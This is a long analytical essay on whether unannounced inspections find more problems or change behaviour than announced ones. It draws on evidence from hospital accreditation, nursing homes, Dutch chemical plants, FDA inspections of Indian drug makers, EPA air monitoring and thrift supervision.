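The Joint Commission can require a hospital to make improvements and, in the end, withdraw its accreditation, but it can't fine the hospital or close it. A hospital that lost accreditation would have to satisfy state inspectors to keep its Medicare income.

### The move to unannounced surveys

For years, hospitals knew in advance the date of the survey they had every three years. From 1993, the Joint Commission also made one-day unannounced visits to a random 5% of the organisations in its main programs, between nine and 30 months after accreditation, according to *JCAHO unveils 2006 fixed performance areas*. At 5% a year, a hospital could expect one of these visits about every 20 years.

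In 1999 the Inspector General of the Department of Health and Human Services, the department's internal watchdog, judged that Joint Commission surveys were unlikely to detect substandard patterns of care, because the teams moved quickly through a tightly structured program and had little time to probe.

The Joint Commission's board voted for unannounced surveys in March 2003. HME News (2003) reported the following month that volunteers would go first and everyone else would follow in 2006. *JCAHO announces upcoming shift to unannounced surveys* reports that the Joint Commission expected up to 100 volunteer hospitals in 2004, and that four large hospital groups, including the Veterans Health Administration, promised to enter some of their hospitals. The Joint Commission did 86 unannounced pilot surveys in 2005. *Watch for these changes during 2006 surveys* (2006) reports that many of these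 organisations liked the process but wanted a few minutes to get organised after the surveyors arrived. The Joint Commission therefore had its surveyors begin with a planning session of their own.

All its surveys became unannounced on 1 January 2006. The random one-day visits ended on 31 December 2007, according to *Random unannounced surveys end in 2007*.

The Joint Commission wanted hospitals to provide good care all the time and introduced the change on the premise that it was the "right thing to do", according to *Evaluating the Impact of Short-Notice Accreditation Assessment on Hospitals’ Patient Safety*. That aim is a reason to expect better conduct between surveys, even if surveyors find no more when they arrive.

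### How much surprise was left

Hospitals could still guess roughly when surveyors would come. Between 2006 and 2008, a hospital's unannounced survey took place in the year it was already due for one. Later surveys were to follow 18 to 39 months after the first unannounced one. A hospital could also name up to 10 "blackout" dates when it preferred not to be surveyed, though surveyors might still come on those dates, according to Relias Media's *Are you prepared for an unannounced visit from the Joint Commission?*.

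The Joint Commission's *Preparing for Your Next Survey* describes much the same rules for behavioral health organisations. Surveyors can return 18 to 36 months after the initial survey but usually do so within nine months of the third anniversary, and the organisation can name dates to avoid. *The Unannounced Survey Process Fact Sheet*, also from The Joint Commission, states that as of 2024 all hospital surveys and all surveys that count for Medicare were unannounced. Some other organisations get an announced first survey, and a few kinds, such as sleep centers and telehealth services, get seven days' notice.

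Under the 18-to-39-month rule, a hospital can be nearly certain that no routine survey will come for the first year and a half. It then enters a window of 21 months, or roughly 450 working days, in which it can't easily guess the date. This resembles the mixed policy that Varas and colleagues derived. Last-minute preparation is hard because a hospital can't bring in extra nurses or keep its corridors tidy for 21 months on the chance of a visit. It can still put off slower work, such as retraining staff, until the window is about to open.

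### What accreditors missed, and what they found after 2006

Medicare checks its accreditors by sending state inspectors to some recently surveyed hospitals and comparing the two sets of results. In 2004 GAO reviewed the results for 500 hospitals that state inspectors had visited in fiscal years 2000 to 2002, when the Joint Commission still announced its regular surveys. The state inspectors found that 157 hospitals failed at least one of Medicare's conditions. The Joint Commission had not identified a comparable failure at 123 of these hospitals (78%).

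State inspectors came without notice, so surprise may explain part of the gap. But they also applied Medicare's conditions rather than the Joint Commission's standards, and came on different days. Inspectors can disagree even when they apply the same rules. *The quality of regulatory judgments of health care inspectors* (Tuijn, 2014) found that Dutch health care inspectors systematically differed in how they judged similar institutions and tended to be more favorable than their agency's standards allowed. The 78% is therefore good evidence that accreditors and state inspectors assessed hospitals very differently, but weak evidence about the effect of notice.

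A change in the miss rate after 2006 would be hard to attribute to surprise alone, because other things changed too. In 2004 the Joint Commission rebuilt its surveys around "tracers", in which surveyors follow the care of individual patients through the hospital instead of reading policies in a meeting room. A 2008 law ended its automatic standing with Medicare, and since 2010 it has had to apply for approval as other accreditors do.

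The Joint Commission's findings rose slightly in 2006. *When you go through an unannounced survey, will you sink or soar?* (2006) reported an early average of 7.4 requirements for improvement per hospital, compared with 5.8 in 2005. A month later, *Hospitals getting more RFIs in 2006* (2006) reported an average of 6.9 as of April, 19% higher than in 2005. Linda Murphy-Knoll, a Joint Commission vice president, said this was "not a huge difference" and thought that tracers and surprise could both have contributed. Surveyors were already using tracers in 2005, so tracers are a less likely cause of the increase, unless surveyors had got better at using them.

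These averages come from different hospitals in different years, and no American hospitals kept announced surveys for comparison. Better conduct between surveys would also have reduced the number of findings. A person quoted by Relias Media compared constant readiness to cleaning a house, which is easier to keep up with than to do once or twice a year. Ehlers, Simonsen and colleagues noted in *Unannounced versus Announced Hospital Surveys* (2017) that before-and-after studies of hospital performance had not shown clearly whether the 2006 change had any effect.

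### The Danish trial

Ehlers and colleagues ran a randomized trial in Danish public hospitals between August 2014 and March 2015. Danish doctors had complained that preparing for accreditation took time away from patients, and the national accreditation institute wanted to know whether to adopt unannounced surveys. The researchers invited all 30 public hospitals, and 23 took part. Twelve received unannounced surveys and 11 announced ones.

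Every hospital received a date for a meeting between its managers and the surveyors, and was led to believe that the survwould take up the two days before it. The surveyors arrived on those days at hospitals in the announced group, but about three months early at hospitals in the unannounced group. Each team was a doctor and a nurse, drawn at random from nine trained surveyors, and checked the same 113 indicators in each department it visited.

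| Result | Unannounced (12 hospitals) | Announced (11 hospitals) |
|---|---|---|
| Any shortfall, all indicators | 340 of 8,519 ratings (4.0%) | 271 of 7,683 ratings (3.5%) |
| Any shortfall, six critical safety standards | 53 of 2,046 (2.6%) | 35 of 1,844 (1.9%) |
| Complete failure to implement, all indicators | 115 of 8,519 (1.35%) | 72 of 7,683 (0.94%) |

On the measure in the first row, surprise surveys found 0.6 percentage points more shortfalls after adjustment for differences between indicators (95% confidence interval from 1.3 points fewer to 2.5 points more). This difference was not statistically significant, and neither was the difference on the six safety standards.

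The researchers planned the trial expecting shortfalls in 5% of ratings at the announced hospitals and 10% at the others. The result counts strongly against such a doubling. But if the true rate with notice was 3.5%, the trial can't rule out that unannounced surveys raised it by 2.5 percentage points, which would be about 70% more shortfalls. It also can't rule out that they found a third fewer.

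The interval is wide because ratings from the same hospital tend to resemble each other. The researchers had planned for a correlation of 0.01 within hospitals, but it was 0.11. They reported a standard error of 0.98 points, about 3.3 times what 16,202 independent ratings would have given. Since standard error shrinks with the square root of the sample size, the trial provided about as much information as 1,500 independent ratings. The standard error is rough because it comes from 100 computer resamplings of the 23 hospitals, and 22 of the resamplings did not produce a usable estimate.

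The last row of the table shows that complete failures, the worst rating, were 44% more common at the hospitals surveyed without notice. The researchers didn't test this difference separately, and with so few hospitals it could easily be chance, though it is in the direction that supporters of unannounced surveys would predict.

A more serious weakness is that the results had no consequences. The organisers had agreed not to publish any hospital's results or let them affect its accreditation, so managers who knew the date had no formal reason to prepare. If they didn't prepare, both groups in effect had surprise surveys, and the trial would have found no difference however useful surprise is. The researchers acknowledged this possibility and looked into rumours that managers had chosen not to prepare, but could not confirm them. Even in normal years, Danish accreditation carried no formal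 financial or organisational penalty, although anyone could read the results online.

Some of the unannounced hospitals may also have been partly prepared, because they expected a survey three months later. Both problems would shrink the difference between the groups. The use of volunteer hospitals could also have affected the results. The researchers thought the seven hospitals that declined did so mainly because their real accreditation survey was due immediately after the trial. They saw no reason to think these hospitals differed in quality.

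The trial favored unannounced surveys in one practical respect, since surveyors did not report trouble finding the people or documents they needed and hospital staff reacted positively. But in 2015 Denmark ended the mandatory accreditation program that the trial was meant to inform (Ellis, Nicolaisen and colleagues, 2020, *Accreditation as a management tool*).

### Nursing homes, drug makers and chemical plants

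*Unannounced, compared with announced inspections* (Klerks, Ketelaars and Robben, 2013) is one of several comparisons by Dutch inspectors. A search of the scientific literature found only three relevant articles. Inspectors then visited Dutch nursing homes without notice and returned later for an announced inspection. The unannounced visits did not reveal more risks, or different ones, but they gave inspectors a better view of the care residents received and reduced the burden of inspection. Announced visits were better for assessing how the home was organised and whether it had what it needed to provide good care.

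Comparing each home with itself removes the effect of differences between homes, which helps when the sample is small. The order of the visits is another problem, because the unannounced one always came first. A home might have fixed its problems before the second visit, which would make announced inspections look worse at finding problems than they are. Or the inspectors might have remembered what they saw the first time, which would make announced inspections look better than they are.

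An earlier Dutch study by Hegger and colleagues compared 25 announced inspections of drug companies with 20 unannounced ones in 2012, as described by Wiering, Blokland and colleagues (2021) in *Inspectieresultaten van aangekondigde en onaangekondigde Brzo-inspecties*. It found no significant difference in the number, type or seriousness of the faults, or in how many companies passed. Only three companies failed, so the pass rates could hardly have differed significantly. Even if all three had been in the unannounced group, the probability of such a split by chance would have been about 8%, above the usual 5% threshold for significance.

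Wiering and colleagues studied a much larger set of inspections, at Dutch sites that store or process large quantities of dangerous chemicals. Regulators there began regular unannounced inspections after a fire in January 2011 destroyed the chemical company Chemie-Pack and caused more than €70 million in damage. The fire began while workers were pumping liquids in a yard where this was forbidden, and it spread to containers that the company was not allowed to keep there. Announced inspections had missed both practices. Investigators later learned that Chemie-Pack had disguised or paused forbidden work during inspections and moved excess chemicals off the site beforehand. The Dutch Safety Board recommended unannounced visits to check whether safety policies existed only on paper.

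Between 2013 and 2017, the regulators carried out 2,162 inspections, of which 300 were unannounced. Inspectors recorded an average of 1.92 violations per announced inspection and 0.81 per unannounced one. Much of that gap arose because announced inspections lasted almost twice as long (2.1 days compared with 1.1) and covered different subjects. Inspectors also chose which sites to visit unannounced rather than picking them at random.

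To deal with this, Wiering and colleagues included only sites that had received both kinds of visit, compared each site with itself over time, and counted violations per day of inspection. After they adjusted for subject and year, inspectors still recorded 0.31 fewer violations a day on unannounced visits. When they also adjusted for the number of violations at the previous inspection, the gap shrank to 0.24 and was no longer statistically significant.

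Most of the gap came from minor violations, which remained significantly less common in unannounced inspections after every adjustment. For the 743 violations that posed an increased danger, the difference was close to zero after adjustment. Inspectors recorded only 31 violations that posed an immediate danger, too few for a reliable comparison.

Wiering and colleagues offer two explanations for the missing minor violations, but the data can't distinguish between them. Inspectors of a complicated plant depend on its engineers to explain it, and on a surprise visit the right engineer may be away, so the inspection may be less thorough. Inspectors may also be more lenient when they arrive unannounced, and not record minor violations they see.

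Australia went further than Denmark on thinner evidence. Ehlers and colleagues report that an early pilot in two accreditation programs indicated that more organisations would fall below the accreditation threshold with short notice than had at their previous survey. The difference might reflect the shorter notice or something else that changed between surveys. *Evaluating the Impact of Short-Notice Accreditation Assessment on Hospitals’ Patient Safety* recounts that, after another trial in 2017, Australia made short-notice assessment mandatory for all public and private hospitals. Notice can be 48 hours, which is enough time to tidy a ward and call in an absent manager but not to retrain staff.

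### Surprise inspections of Indian drug plants

The strongest evidence that unannounced inspections find more comes from factories whose managers had a lot to lose. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which regulates medicines in the United States, also inspects the foreign plants that supply the country. It usually arrives unannounced at American plants, but for years it gave foreign plants weeks or months of notice. Eban (2019) describes what happened when the agency's India office stopped giving notice.

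Altaf Lal, who took over that office in 2013, concluded that companies were staging their inspections. Some plants had instructed employees in internal memos to create false records before the FDA came. The companies arranged the inspectors' travel, hotel staff passed on their itineraries, and executives shared the information in a WhatsApp group. In December 2013 the FDA approved Lal's plan to give short notice or none, and his colleague Atul Agrawal began booking travel through the American embassy to avoid leaks from the FDA's own office.

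The first visit, in January 2014, was to a plant owned by Ranbaxy, which had pleaded guilty to seven felonies the year before. Agrawal feared that word of the Monday inspection had leaked, so he moved it to Sunday morning. The inspectors found dozens of workers preparing documents for the next day. Some were backdating training and cleaning records, and a notebook on one desk listed the documents they still had to forge. The FDA sent a warning letter and blocked the plant's drugs from the United States. At another plant, inspectors found perfect paperwork for sterility tests on samples that did not exist.

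The FDA had not announced the date, but the plant had apparently learned it. The inspectors caught the forgery because they came a day earlier than the staff expected and saw the preparations rather than the result. A random visit some weeks before might have found only blank forms.

Eban reports that the share of inspections with the FDA's most serious outcome, "official action indicated", rose by almost 60% during the program, but she doesn't give the underlying numbers. The change in notice can't explain the whole rise, because the FDA also changed who arranged the travel and who ran the inspections, and it may have changed which plants it visited. The choice of plants can affect the share a lot. Across the whole FDA, the share with the most serious outcome rose from 13% in the 2019 fiscal year to 30% in 2021, according to GAO's *Drug Safety* (2024). This was probably because the agency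 concentrated on plants it already had cause to suspect during the pandemic.

The individual cases are stronger evidence than the 60%. An announced inspection would probably not have found workers forging records for that same inspection. The cases show that some plants used advance notice to deceive the FDA, but not how many did.

The FDA ended the program in July 2015. It later said only that it had made the decision after evaluating the pilot.

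### The second pilot and the expansion of 2025

RAPS's *Unannounced FDA inspections have started in India, not China* reports that Congress later told the FDA to try again, and a new pilot began in India in March 2022. On GAO's advice, the agency planned from the start how it would compare announced and unannounced inspections, including their findings, cost and time. Plants in the pilot get at least eight weeks' notice of an announced inspection and up to 72 hours' notice of an "unannounced" one, though they may get less than an hour. Eban quotes an FDA investigator who said that plants given a weekend's notice will "put up a building."

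By May 2024 the FDA had begun 114 pilot inspections in India, 94 of them unannounced, and 28 in China, 16 of them unannounced. It planned about 250 of each kind and expected the final evaluation to take several years. GAO also reported practical difficulties. For safety, the FDA sends two investigators on each unannounced pilot inspection, instead of the usual one. In the first phase, investigators arrived at one plant that had gone out of business and another that was not ready for inspection, and twice they found another country's regulator already there.

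The pilot may produce another null result even if surprise works as well as Eban's figure suggests, because 500 inspections might be too few to detect the effect. Suppose that 7% of announced inspections end in the most serious outcome and that surprise raises this by 60%, to 11.2%. A comparison of 250 announced inspections with 250 unannounced ones would then have only about a 37% chance of finding a statistically significant difference. If the rate for announced inspections were 13% and rose by the same proportion, the chance would be about 64%.

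In May 2025, with the question still unsettled, the FDA announced that it would expand unannounced inspections of foreign plants, a day after an executive order on drug manufacturing (Eglovitch and Mezher, 2025, *FDA to expand unannounced foreign inspections after Trump executive order*). The FDA called advance notice for foreign companies a double standard and said that surprise inspections would expose those who falsify records. It also said that its foreign inspections found serious deficiencies more than twice as often as its domestic ones, despite the notice. That may be a good reason to inspect foreign plants more, but it doesn't show that surprise works better, because the FDA was finding these problems on announced visits.

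News India Times' *US Regulator Steps Up Surprise Inspections At Indian Drugmakers* reports that 87% of the FDA's audits in India were unannounced in the latest fiscal year to 31 March, up from 47% the year before. This helps the agency treat foreign and American plants alike. It also leaves fewer announced inspections to compare with the unannounced ones, and that comparison becomes less reliable if the remaining 13% are at unusual plants.

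The recent totals show no jump in serious findings. Rediff's *Indian pharma companies see sharp drop in adverse USFDA findings in 2025* (2026) reports that 11 of 212 inspections of Indian drug plants had the most serious outcome in 2025, compared with 20 of 284 in 2024. The fall from 7.0% to 5.2% is small enough to be chance. The share of inspections with milder deficiencies rose from 37% to 43%. An analyst quoted by Rediff thought that earlier enforcement had already weeded out the weaker plants. If so, surprise inspections could be finding a larger share of existing problems even as the total falls. The figures fit equally well with surprise making little difference.

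### How much weight the null results can bear

Unannounced inspections can find more only if an organisation has something it could hide before an announced visit, and a reason to hide it. At Ranbaxy, the missing records were easy to forge, and a failed inspection could shut the plant out of the American market. In the Danish trial, hospital managers had little to gain from hiding anything. Many accreditation standards also cover whether a hospital has a policy and a system for following it, and a missing policy is as easy to find with notice as without.

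Comparisons of averages also have trouble detecting a rare problem. Suppose that one hospital in 20 stages its surveys. The chance that the 12 Danish hospitals surveyed without notice included none of these is 0.95^12, or about 54%. The chemical study covered many more sites but has a similar limitation. If surprise revealed one extra dangerous violation in every 20 visits, the average would rise by 0.05 per visit. The difference in that category was 0.06 per day, which was statistically indistinguishable from chance, though one site like Chemie-Pack in every 20 would matter a great deal to the people living nearby.

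The simpler explanation, that surprise adds little, is still plausible. Researchers studied hospitals, nursing homes, drug makers and chemical plants, and none found that unannounced visits detected significantly more than announced ones. Wiering and colleagues cite a study of private audits in various industries with the same result. The studies have different flaws, so a single shared mistake is less likely to explain all their results. The chemical plant inspections were real and had consequences, so the main objection to the Danish trial doesn't apply to them. If most organisations regularly cleaned up serious violations just before an announced visit, a study of 2,162 inspections should have shown signs of it.

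Perhaps most faults are ones that staff don't know about or can't fix in a few weeks. If so, a regulator that made every visit a surprise because of Chemie-Pack might catch the next company like it but understand the other sites less well.

These two readings are compatible. The studies suggest that surprise probably doesn't greatly increase the number of findings at ordinary, reasonably honest organisations. They provide little evidence about the few that cheat, which do exist, as the cases from India and the Netherlands show. A regulator can therefore justify some surprise visits as protection against deception, even if it doesn't expect them to find more on average, and keep announced visits for questions that need documents and engineers. The Dutch chemical regulators do roughly this, with about one in seven inspections unannounced.

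Counting findings also does not show whether care became steadier between visits, which the Joint Commission said it wanted. Wiering and colleagues did not measure whether surprise changed how companies behaved, but they point to work by Kang (2019) on the quality of care in nursing homes. Kang found that announced inspections improved quality more but the improvement soon faded, while the smaller improvement after unannounced inspections lasted longer.

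## How organisations behave when they can predict a visit

Kang's finding is about what nursing homes do, not what inspectors record. Researchers have used payrolls, death records and satellite images to track changes in nursing homes, hospitals and city air around the time of inspections, including on days when no inspector was present. In each case, conduct or results were better when a check was likely or under way, and most of the improvement disappeared afterwards.

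### Nursing homes between inspections

American nursing homes must report every shift their care staff work, based on payroll records. Gandhi and colleagues combined these reports for 2017–2019 with data on residents' care and deaths for 2013–2019. They built an index of each home's effort. The index rises mainly with the hours of care per resident, especially from registered nurses and at weekends, and falls when the home gives more residents antipsychotic drugs, which are commonly used to sedate them. They compared each home with itself at different points between inspections.

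A home's effort jumps in the week of its inspection and then drops most of the way back. It stays slightly raised for about 20 weeks, while inspectors may return to check that the home has corrected its violations. Effort is lowest in the middle of the cycle and climbs again once the next inspection becomes likely. Residents' chances of surviving the next four weeks follow the same U shape. An increase in effort of one standard deviation goes with 5.4% lower mortality, although effort usually varies by much less than one standard deviation between inspections.

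Gandhi and colleagues tested whether the pattern could arise from homes having sicker residents in the middle of the cycle. They predicted each resident's survival from information recorded before admission, and found no detectable change in the prediction over the cycle. The pattern was similar when they followed residents for a year, so the extra survivors were not people who died a few weeks later. Short-stay patients, many of them recovering from a hospital stay, account for nearly all of the effect.

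The homes seem to predict inspections from the calendar rather than from tip-offs. In states that inspect more often, homes raise their effort sooner. For-profit homes respond more than non-profit ones, and their residents' survival varies more over the inspection cycle.

The 5.4% figure is a less reliable guide to what extra nurses would achieve. Managers who expect an inspection may also supervise staff more closely or follow care protocols more strictly, which payroll records don't capture. The analysis would then attribute the effects of those changes to the index too. This matters less for judging inspections, since the threat of a visit prompts all of these changes together.

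### What random dates would add

Gandhi and colleagues estimate that making inspection dates unpredictable would increase homes' effort as much as carrying out 10% more inspections. They simulated this schedule rather than observing it, so the estimate depends on their model of how homes choose their level of effort.

In the model, a home chooses its effort each week. Effort costs money, each further increase costs more than the last, and sudden changes in either direction carry an extra cost. If an inspection comes, the home does better the more effort it has accumulated, but old effort counts for little. The accumulated stock s in week w is roughly 0.75 times that week's effort plus 0.25 times the previous week's stock:

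s(w) = 0.75 e(w) + 0.25 s(w − 1)

About 94% of the stock comes from the latest two weeks. A home that has just been inspected gains almost nothing by working hard now, because that effort will no longer count at the next inspection.

The researchers chose the cost figures that best reproduced the effort they had observed over the cycle. They then calculated how homes would respond if an inspection were equally likely every week, averaging one every 53 weeks. Spreading the risk evenly produces more effort on average than concentrating it in a few weeks, because homes respond less to each further increase in risk. Raising the weekly chance of inspection from zero to 2% prompts more extra effort than raising it from 8% to 10%. Finally, the researchers converted effort into deaths using the relationship they had measured.

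| Timing of inspections | Lives saved a year, current frequency | Lives saved a year, 25% more inspections | Regulator's information, current frequency |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed date | 771 | 973 | 56.3% |
| Current pattern | 886 | 1,112 | 56.3% |
| Same chance every week | 978 | 1,225 | 54.8% |

Lives saved are measured against having no inspections. Inspecting on random dates saves 92 more lives than the current pattern, a gain of about 10%. Since 25% more inspections would save about 25% more lives, switching to random dates saves about as many lives as adding roughly 1,550 inspections a year, an increase of about 10%.

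The ranking of the three schedules is more believable than the exact numbers. Gandhi and colleagues give a 95% confidence interval of 88 to 96 for the 92 extra lives, but it covers only uncertainty in the model's parameters. In the November 2025 version, the gain was 12%, or about 104 lives, which is outside that interval. The interval also seems to leave out uncertainty in the link between effort and survival, which alone could move every figure for lives saved up or down by about 30%. The 10% gain would stay the same, because the figures for all the schedules would change by the same proportion.

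Gandhi and colleagues find that adding 25% more inspections saves 226 lives under the current pattern and 247 under random dates, a difference of about 9%. They report that adding inspections is 50% more effective at saving lives when dates are unpredictable, but that figure appears to include the gain from switching to random dates.

The last column of the table measures how much of the variation in homes' quality the regulator can account for in an average week. Random inspection dates would lower this from 56.3% to 54.8%, a fall that Gandhi and colleagues treat as minor. However, 46.7 points of the total are lasting differences between homes, which the model assumes the regulator already knows. Only 9.6 points come from knowing how a home has changed recently, and random dates would remove 1.5 of those, or about a sixth. The regulator would therefore lose some of the information that helps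 it notice a home that has recently got worse. That may still be a good trade, since the regulator would have to value each percentage point at about 62 lives a year to prefer the current schedule.

Completely random dates would also conflict with the 15-month rule. If an inspection were equally likely every week and the average gap were 53 weeks, about 29% of gaps would be longer than 15 months. Congress could relax the rule, or inspectors could randomize dates within it and give up some of the 10%.

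### The week when inspectors are on site

Chen and Dillender (2025), in *Government Monitoring of Health Care Quality*, found that nursing homes bring in more and better-qualified staff during inspections. They also admit fewer patients and temporarily discharge more, so inspectors see more staff per patient. Nearly all of these changes end as soon as the inspection does. Gandhi and colleagues found that the jump in staffing lasts about four days, while an average inspection lasts about five.

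Some of the extra staff may be there to show inspectors around and answer their questions. Either way, inspectors do not see an ordinary week. Their ratings are still useful, because Chen and Dillender found that admission to a higher-rated home lowered patients' risk of death. If most homes make themselves look better by a similar amount, the better ones still get higher ratings, even though the inspection overstates the quality of all of them.

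Hospitals also change when inspectors arrive. Barnett, Olenski and Jena (2017), in *Patient Mortality During Unannounced Accreditation Surveys at US Hospitals*, studied Medicare patients at 1,984 hospitals that had unannounced Joint Commission surveys between 2008 and 2012. According to *Lower Mortality During TJC Surveys*, they compared patients admitted during the survey week with those admitted in the three weeks on either side. Of patients admitted in survey weeks, 7.03% died within 30 days, compared with 7.21% in the other weeks. At major teaching hospitals the rates were 5.93% and 6.41%. After adjustment for patients' characteristics, the difference at these hospitals was 0.38 percentage points (95% confidence interval 0.03 to 0.74).

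This is a good design for testing whether a survey in progress affects patients. Heart attacks happen regardless of the surveyors' schedule, and the hospital doesn't know the date. Comparing weeks close together at the same hospitals removes most differences between hospitals and seasons. Admissions and length of stay did not change significantly, so hospitals do not seem to have turned away difficult patients. One small gap is that hospitals can name dates to avoid. If they chose weeks when they expected disruption, those weeks would be more likely to end up in the comparison group.

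It is harder to explain why fewer patients died. Medical Xpress' *Hospital patients less likely to die when accreditation surveys are underway* (2017) reports no difference in preventable pressure ulcers or non-fatal cardiac arrests, and only a small reduction in preventable complications after surgery. Jena called a survey "an enormous fire drill" and had thought the distraction might harm patients. He suggested that staff may concentrate better under observation, but the study did not measure concentration. It also had no announced surveys for comparison, so it can't separate the effect of surprise from that of the surveyors' presence.

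If a survey led to a lasting improvement, mortality would fall in the survey week and stay down, so patients admitted three weeks afterwards would do better than those admitted three weeks before. The comparison would also understate such an improvement, because half of the comparison weeks come after the survey. A permanent cut in mortality of 0.2 percentage points would appear as a difference of only 0.1 points. A hospital that had improved months earlier because it expected a survey would show no difference. The study therefore provides evidence of a temporary effect, but it can't show whether the 2006 move to unannounced surveys made hospitals safer all year round.

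The temporary effect saves few lives by itself. With one survey week every three years, a fall of 0.18 points in that week lowers average mortality over the three years by about 0.001 points. If accreditation saves many lives, it must do so through changes in the other 155 weeks.

A hospital that could keep its mortality at the survey-week level all year would have about 2.5% fewer deaths. This figure is better treated as an optimistic guess about the effect of posting inspectors there permanently than as an estimate of it, because staff can't keep up a week's extra effort for a year and may get used to being watched.

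### Air pollution on unmonitored days

Air pollution monitoring allows a closer comparison between occasional and continuous observation. The US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) requires counties to keep the concentration of fine particles below set limits. A county that exceeds them faces stricter rules for its factories and can lose federal highway money. Many monitoring sites sample only every sixth day, on dates the EPA publishes before the year begins.

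Zou (2021), in *Unwatched Pollution*, studied sites where ground monitors ran only one day in six, using a satellite that passed over every day at about 10:30 in the morning. At 1,193 sites between 2001 and 2013, particle pollution was 1.6% higher on unmonitored days, a gap about as large as the usual difference between weekdays and weekends. Pollution was level across the five unmonitored days and dropped sharply on the sixth, when the monitors ran.

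Few natural causes could follow a six-day calendar, and Zou's further tests make a coincidence very unlikely. There was no gap at sites with daily monitoring, or around monitors that followed the same calendar but measured pollutants with no legal limit. When the EPA retired a site from its network, the gap there closed.

The gap was much larger than average when a county had more to lose, reaching more than 7% after a month in which fine particles exceeded the annual legal standard. It was close to zero when the air had recently been clean. Zou argues that local governments probably play a part, because they follow the readings closely and factories usually can't see the latest ones. Cities were about 10% more likely to issue an air quality warning, which asks people to drive less and save energy, on a day when the monitor was running. This difference accounts for only about 100 of the 6,232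 warnings in the data, so other measures must explain most of the gap.

Daily monitoring leaves no unmonitored days on which to behave differently, but that doesn't prove it makes the air cleaner. The best evidence on this comes from the retired sites, where pollution rose on former sampling days after the monitor closed and hardly changed on other days. Sampling had therefore made the air cleaner one day in six without pushing the pollution onto the other five. If local governments and factories could repeat those reductions every day, the benefit of continuous monitoring would be roughly six times as large. They might not manage it, because people who leave the car at home after an occasional warning may ignore one that comes every morning.

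More frequent sampling might be enough. At sites that sampled every third day, the gap was under 0.3% and not statistically significant, although Zou found a significant response at such sites far from a daily monitor. According to EPA figures from 1993, a site cost about $21,000 a year if it sampled every sixth day and $41,000 if it sampled every day. Upgrading about 600 sites to daily sampling would add about $12 million a year to the $48 million already spent on the whole network.

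Continuous monitoring also helps only if the monitor stays on. A permanent observer can be worse than an occasional one if the organisation can switch it off on the days that matter. Local governments, for example, often run the air-quality monitors that determine whether they comply. Mu, Rubin and Zou (2021), in *What’s Missing in Environmental (Self-)Monitoring*, tested whether these monitors tended to shut down when local officials were forecasting bad air. Among more than 1,300 monitors, they found groups that showed this pattern in 14 metropolitan areas.

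### Random dates or chosen targets

The results for nursing homes and air monitors support making visits harder to predict. *The Value of Regulatory Discretion* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2018) reports an experiment in the Indian state of Gujarat that seems at first to suggest the opposite. The researchers worked with the state's pollution regulator to double the inspection rate at randomly chosen industrial plants, but compliance rose only slightly.

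*The Value of Regulatory Discretion*, a summary by J-PAL, a research network that runs such trials, describes how researchers assigned 481 heavily polluting plants to the extra inspections and left 479 as they were. Each plant in the first group had at least one inspection in the first quarter of the year and a 66% chance of another in each later quarter, or about three a year. The regulator could close a plant or cut off its utilities, but it could not choose which plants received the extra inspections.

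Duflo and colleagues think this last condition explains the weak result. The random inspections found fewer extreme violators than the inspections the regulator chose itself. The regulator chose to visit half the plants less than once a year and the plants it expected to be dirtiest up to ten times. In the researchers' model, visits chosen this way reduced pollution three times as much as the same number of random visits. The threefold difference comes from simulations, but the experiment itself is good evidence that adding visits achieves little if most go to plants where the regulator has no serious problem to act on.

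Gujarat tested random selection of plants rather than random timing. The first visit always came in the first quarter, so the dates were partly predictable. Gandhi and colleagues kept the number of inspections the same and changed only the dates. A regulator can use judgement to decide how often to visit each site and chance to decide when. If the dirtiest plants had ten visits a year on random dates, each would face about a 57% chance of at least one in any month. A plant with a visit every two years on average would face about a 4% chance, and neither kind of plant could relax just because an inspector had recently left.

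If a plant's record determines how often inspectors come, the plant has another reason to comply, because a better record brings fewer visits. Imperfect information can be enough to target inspections this way. Nursing-home ratings, for example, can help a regulator decide where to send inspectors more often, because they rank homes usefully even though the homes prepare for the inspection.

But judgement can also be wrong or corrupt. J-PAL notes that fixed rules make it harder for officials to pursue their own goals instead of the policy. An official who chooses which plants to inspect can leave out a friend's plant. Even an honest regulator learns little about places it seldom visits, and Duflo and colleagues found that the Gujarat regulator had poor information about how much plants polluted. A regulator that sends nearly all its inspectors to plants it already suspects may never discover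 that it suspects the wrong ones.

Choosing some sites at random would guard against both problems but make visits less effective overall. If a random visit achieves a third as much as a targeted one, assigning a fifth of all visits at random would reduce the total effect by about 13%. The actual loss would probably be smaller, because the regulator could give up its least promising targeted visits first.

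## Constant presence in banks and meat plants, and whether inspectors stay independent

A direct test of resident inspectors would post them at some randomly chosen sites, send visiting inspectors to the others for the same number of hours, and compare the accidents or losses that followed. The closest banking studies instead looked at banks that lost most of their supervisors or whose supervisors moved further away, so they measure the effects of reduced or more distant supervision. The evidence on whether an inspector should be based inside the bank consists mostly of case histories and expert opinion.

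### Thrifts that lost their supervisors

Savings and loan associations, or thrifts, took deposits and lent mainly to home buyers. In the early 1980s, twelve regional Federal Home Loan Banks supervised them. In 1983 the regional bank for Arkansas, Louisiana, Mississippi, New Mexico and Texas moved from Little Rock to Dallas within a few months of getting approval. Of the 48 people in its supervision division, 37 resigned rather than move, and only two of those who stayed were field supervisors. Those two covered almost 500 thrifts across 550,000 square miles, or about 250 thrifts each. Later in the decade, a field supervisor normally handled no more than three thrifts.

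Kandrac and Schlusche (2021), in *The Effect of Bank Supervision and Examination on Risk Taking*, treated the office's move as a natural experiment, which was suitable because the move had nothing to do with the thrifts' condition. Texas had wanted the office since the 1950s, but Arkansas's members of Congress blocked the move until their influence waned. The rules for thrifts also stayed the same, so the study can separate the effects of supervision from those of regulation.

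The 2018 version of the study, *The Effect of Bank Supervision on Risk Taking*, compares federally chartered thrifts in the district with those elsewhere, before and after the move. Its main measure of risk is the share of assets in commercial property loans, development and construction loans, and subsidiaries allowed to do business that the thrifts themselves could not. Congress had recently given thrifts much more freedom to make such investments, and few thrift managers had experience with them.

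After the move, this share rose about 3.5 percentage points more in the district than elsewhere, adjusted for local conditions and the thrifts' finances. By the end of 1985 the gap exceeded seven points. The district's thrifts also grew 15 to 21% more than others. Their reported capital ratios rose slightly, but only because they relied more on accounting items such as goodwill and deferred losses. Without those items, capital fell by about 1% of assets. Thrifts nationally had tangible net worth of less than 1% of assets on average. If a thrift with that little net worth put an extra 7% of its assets into risky loans, losing a seventh of that money would have wiped out its net worth.

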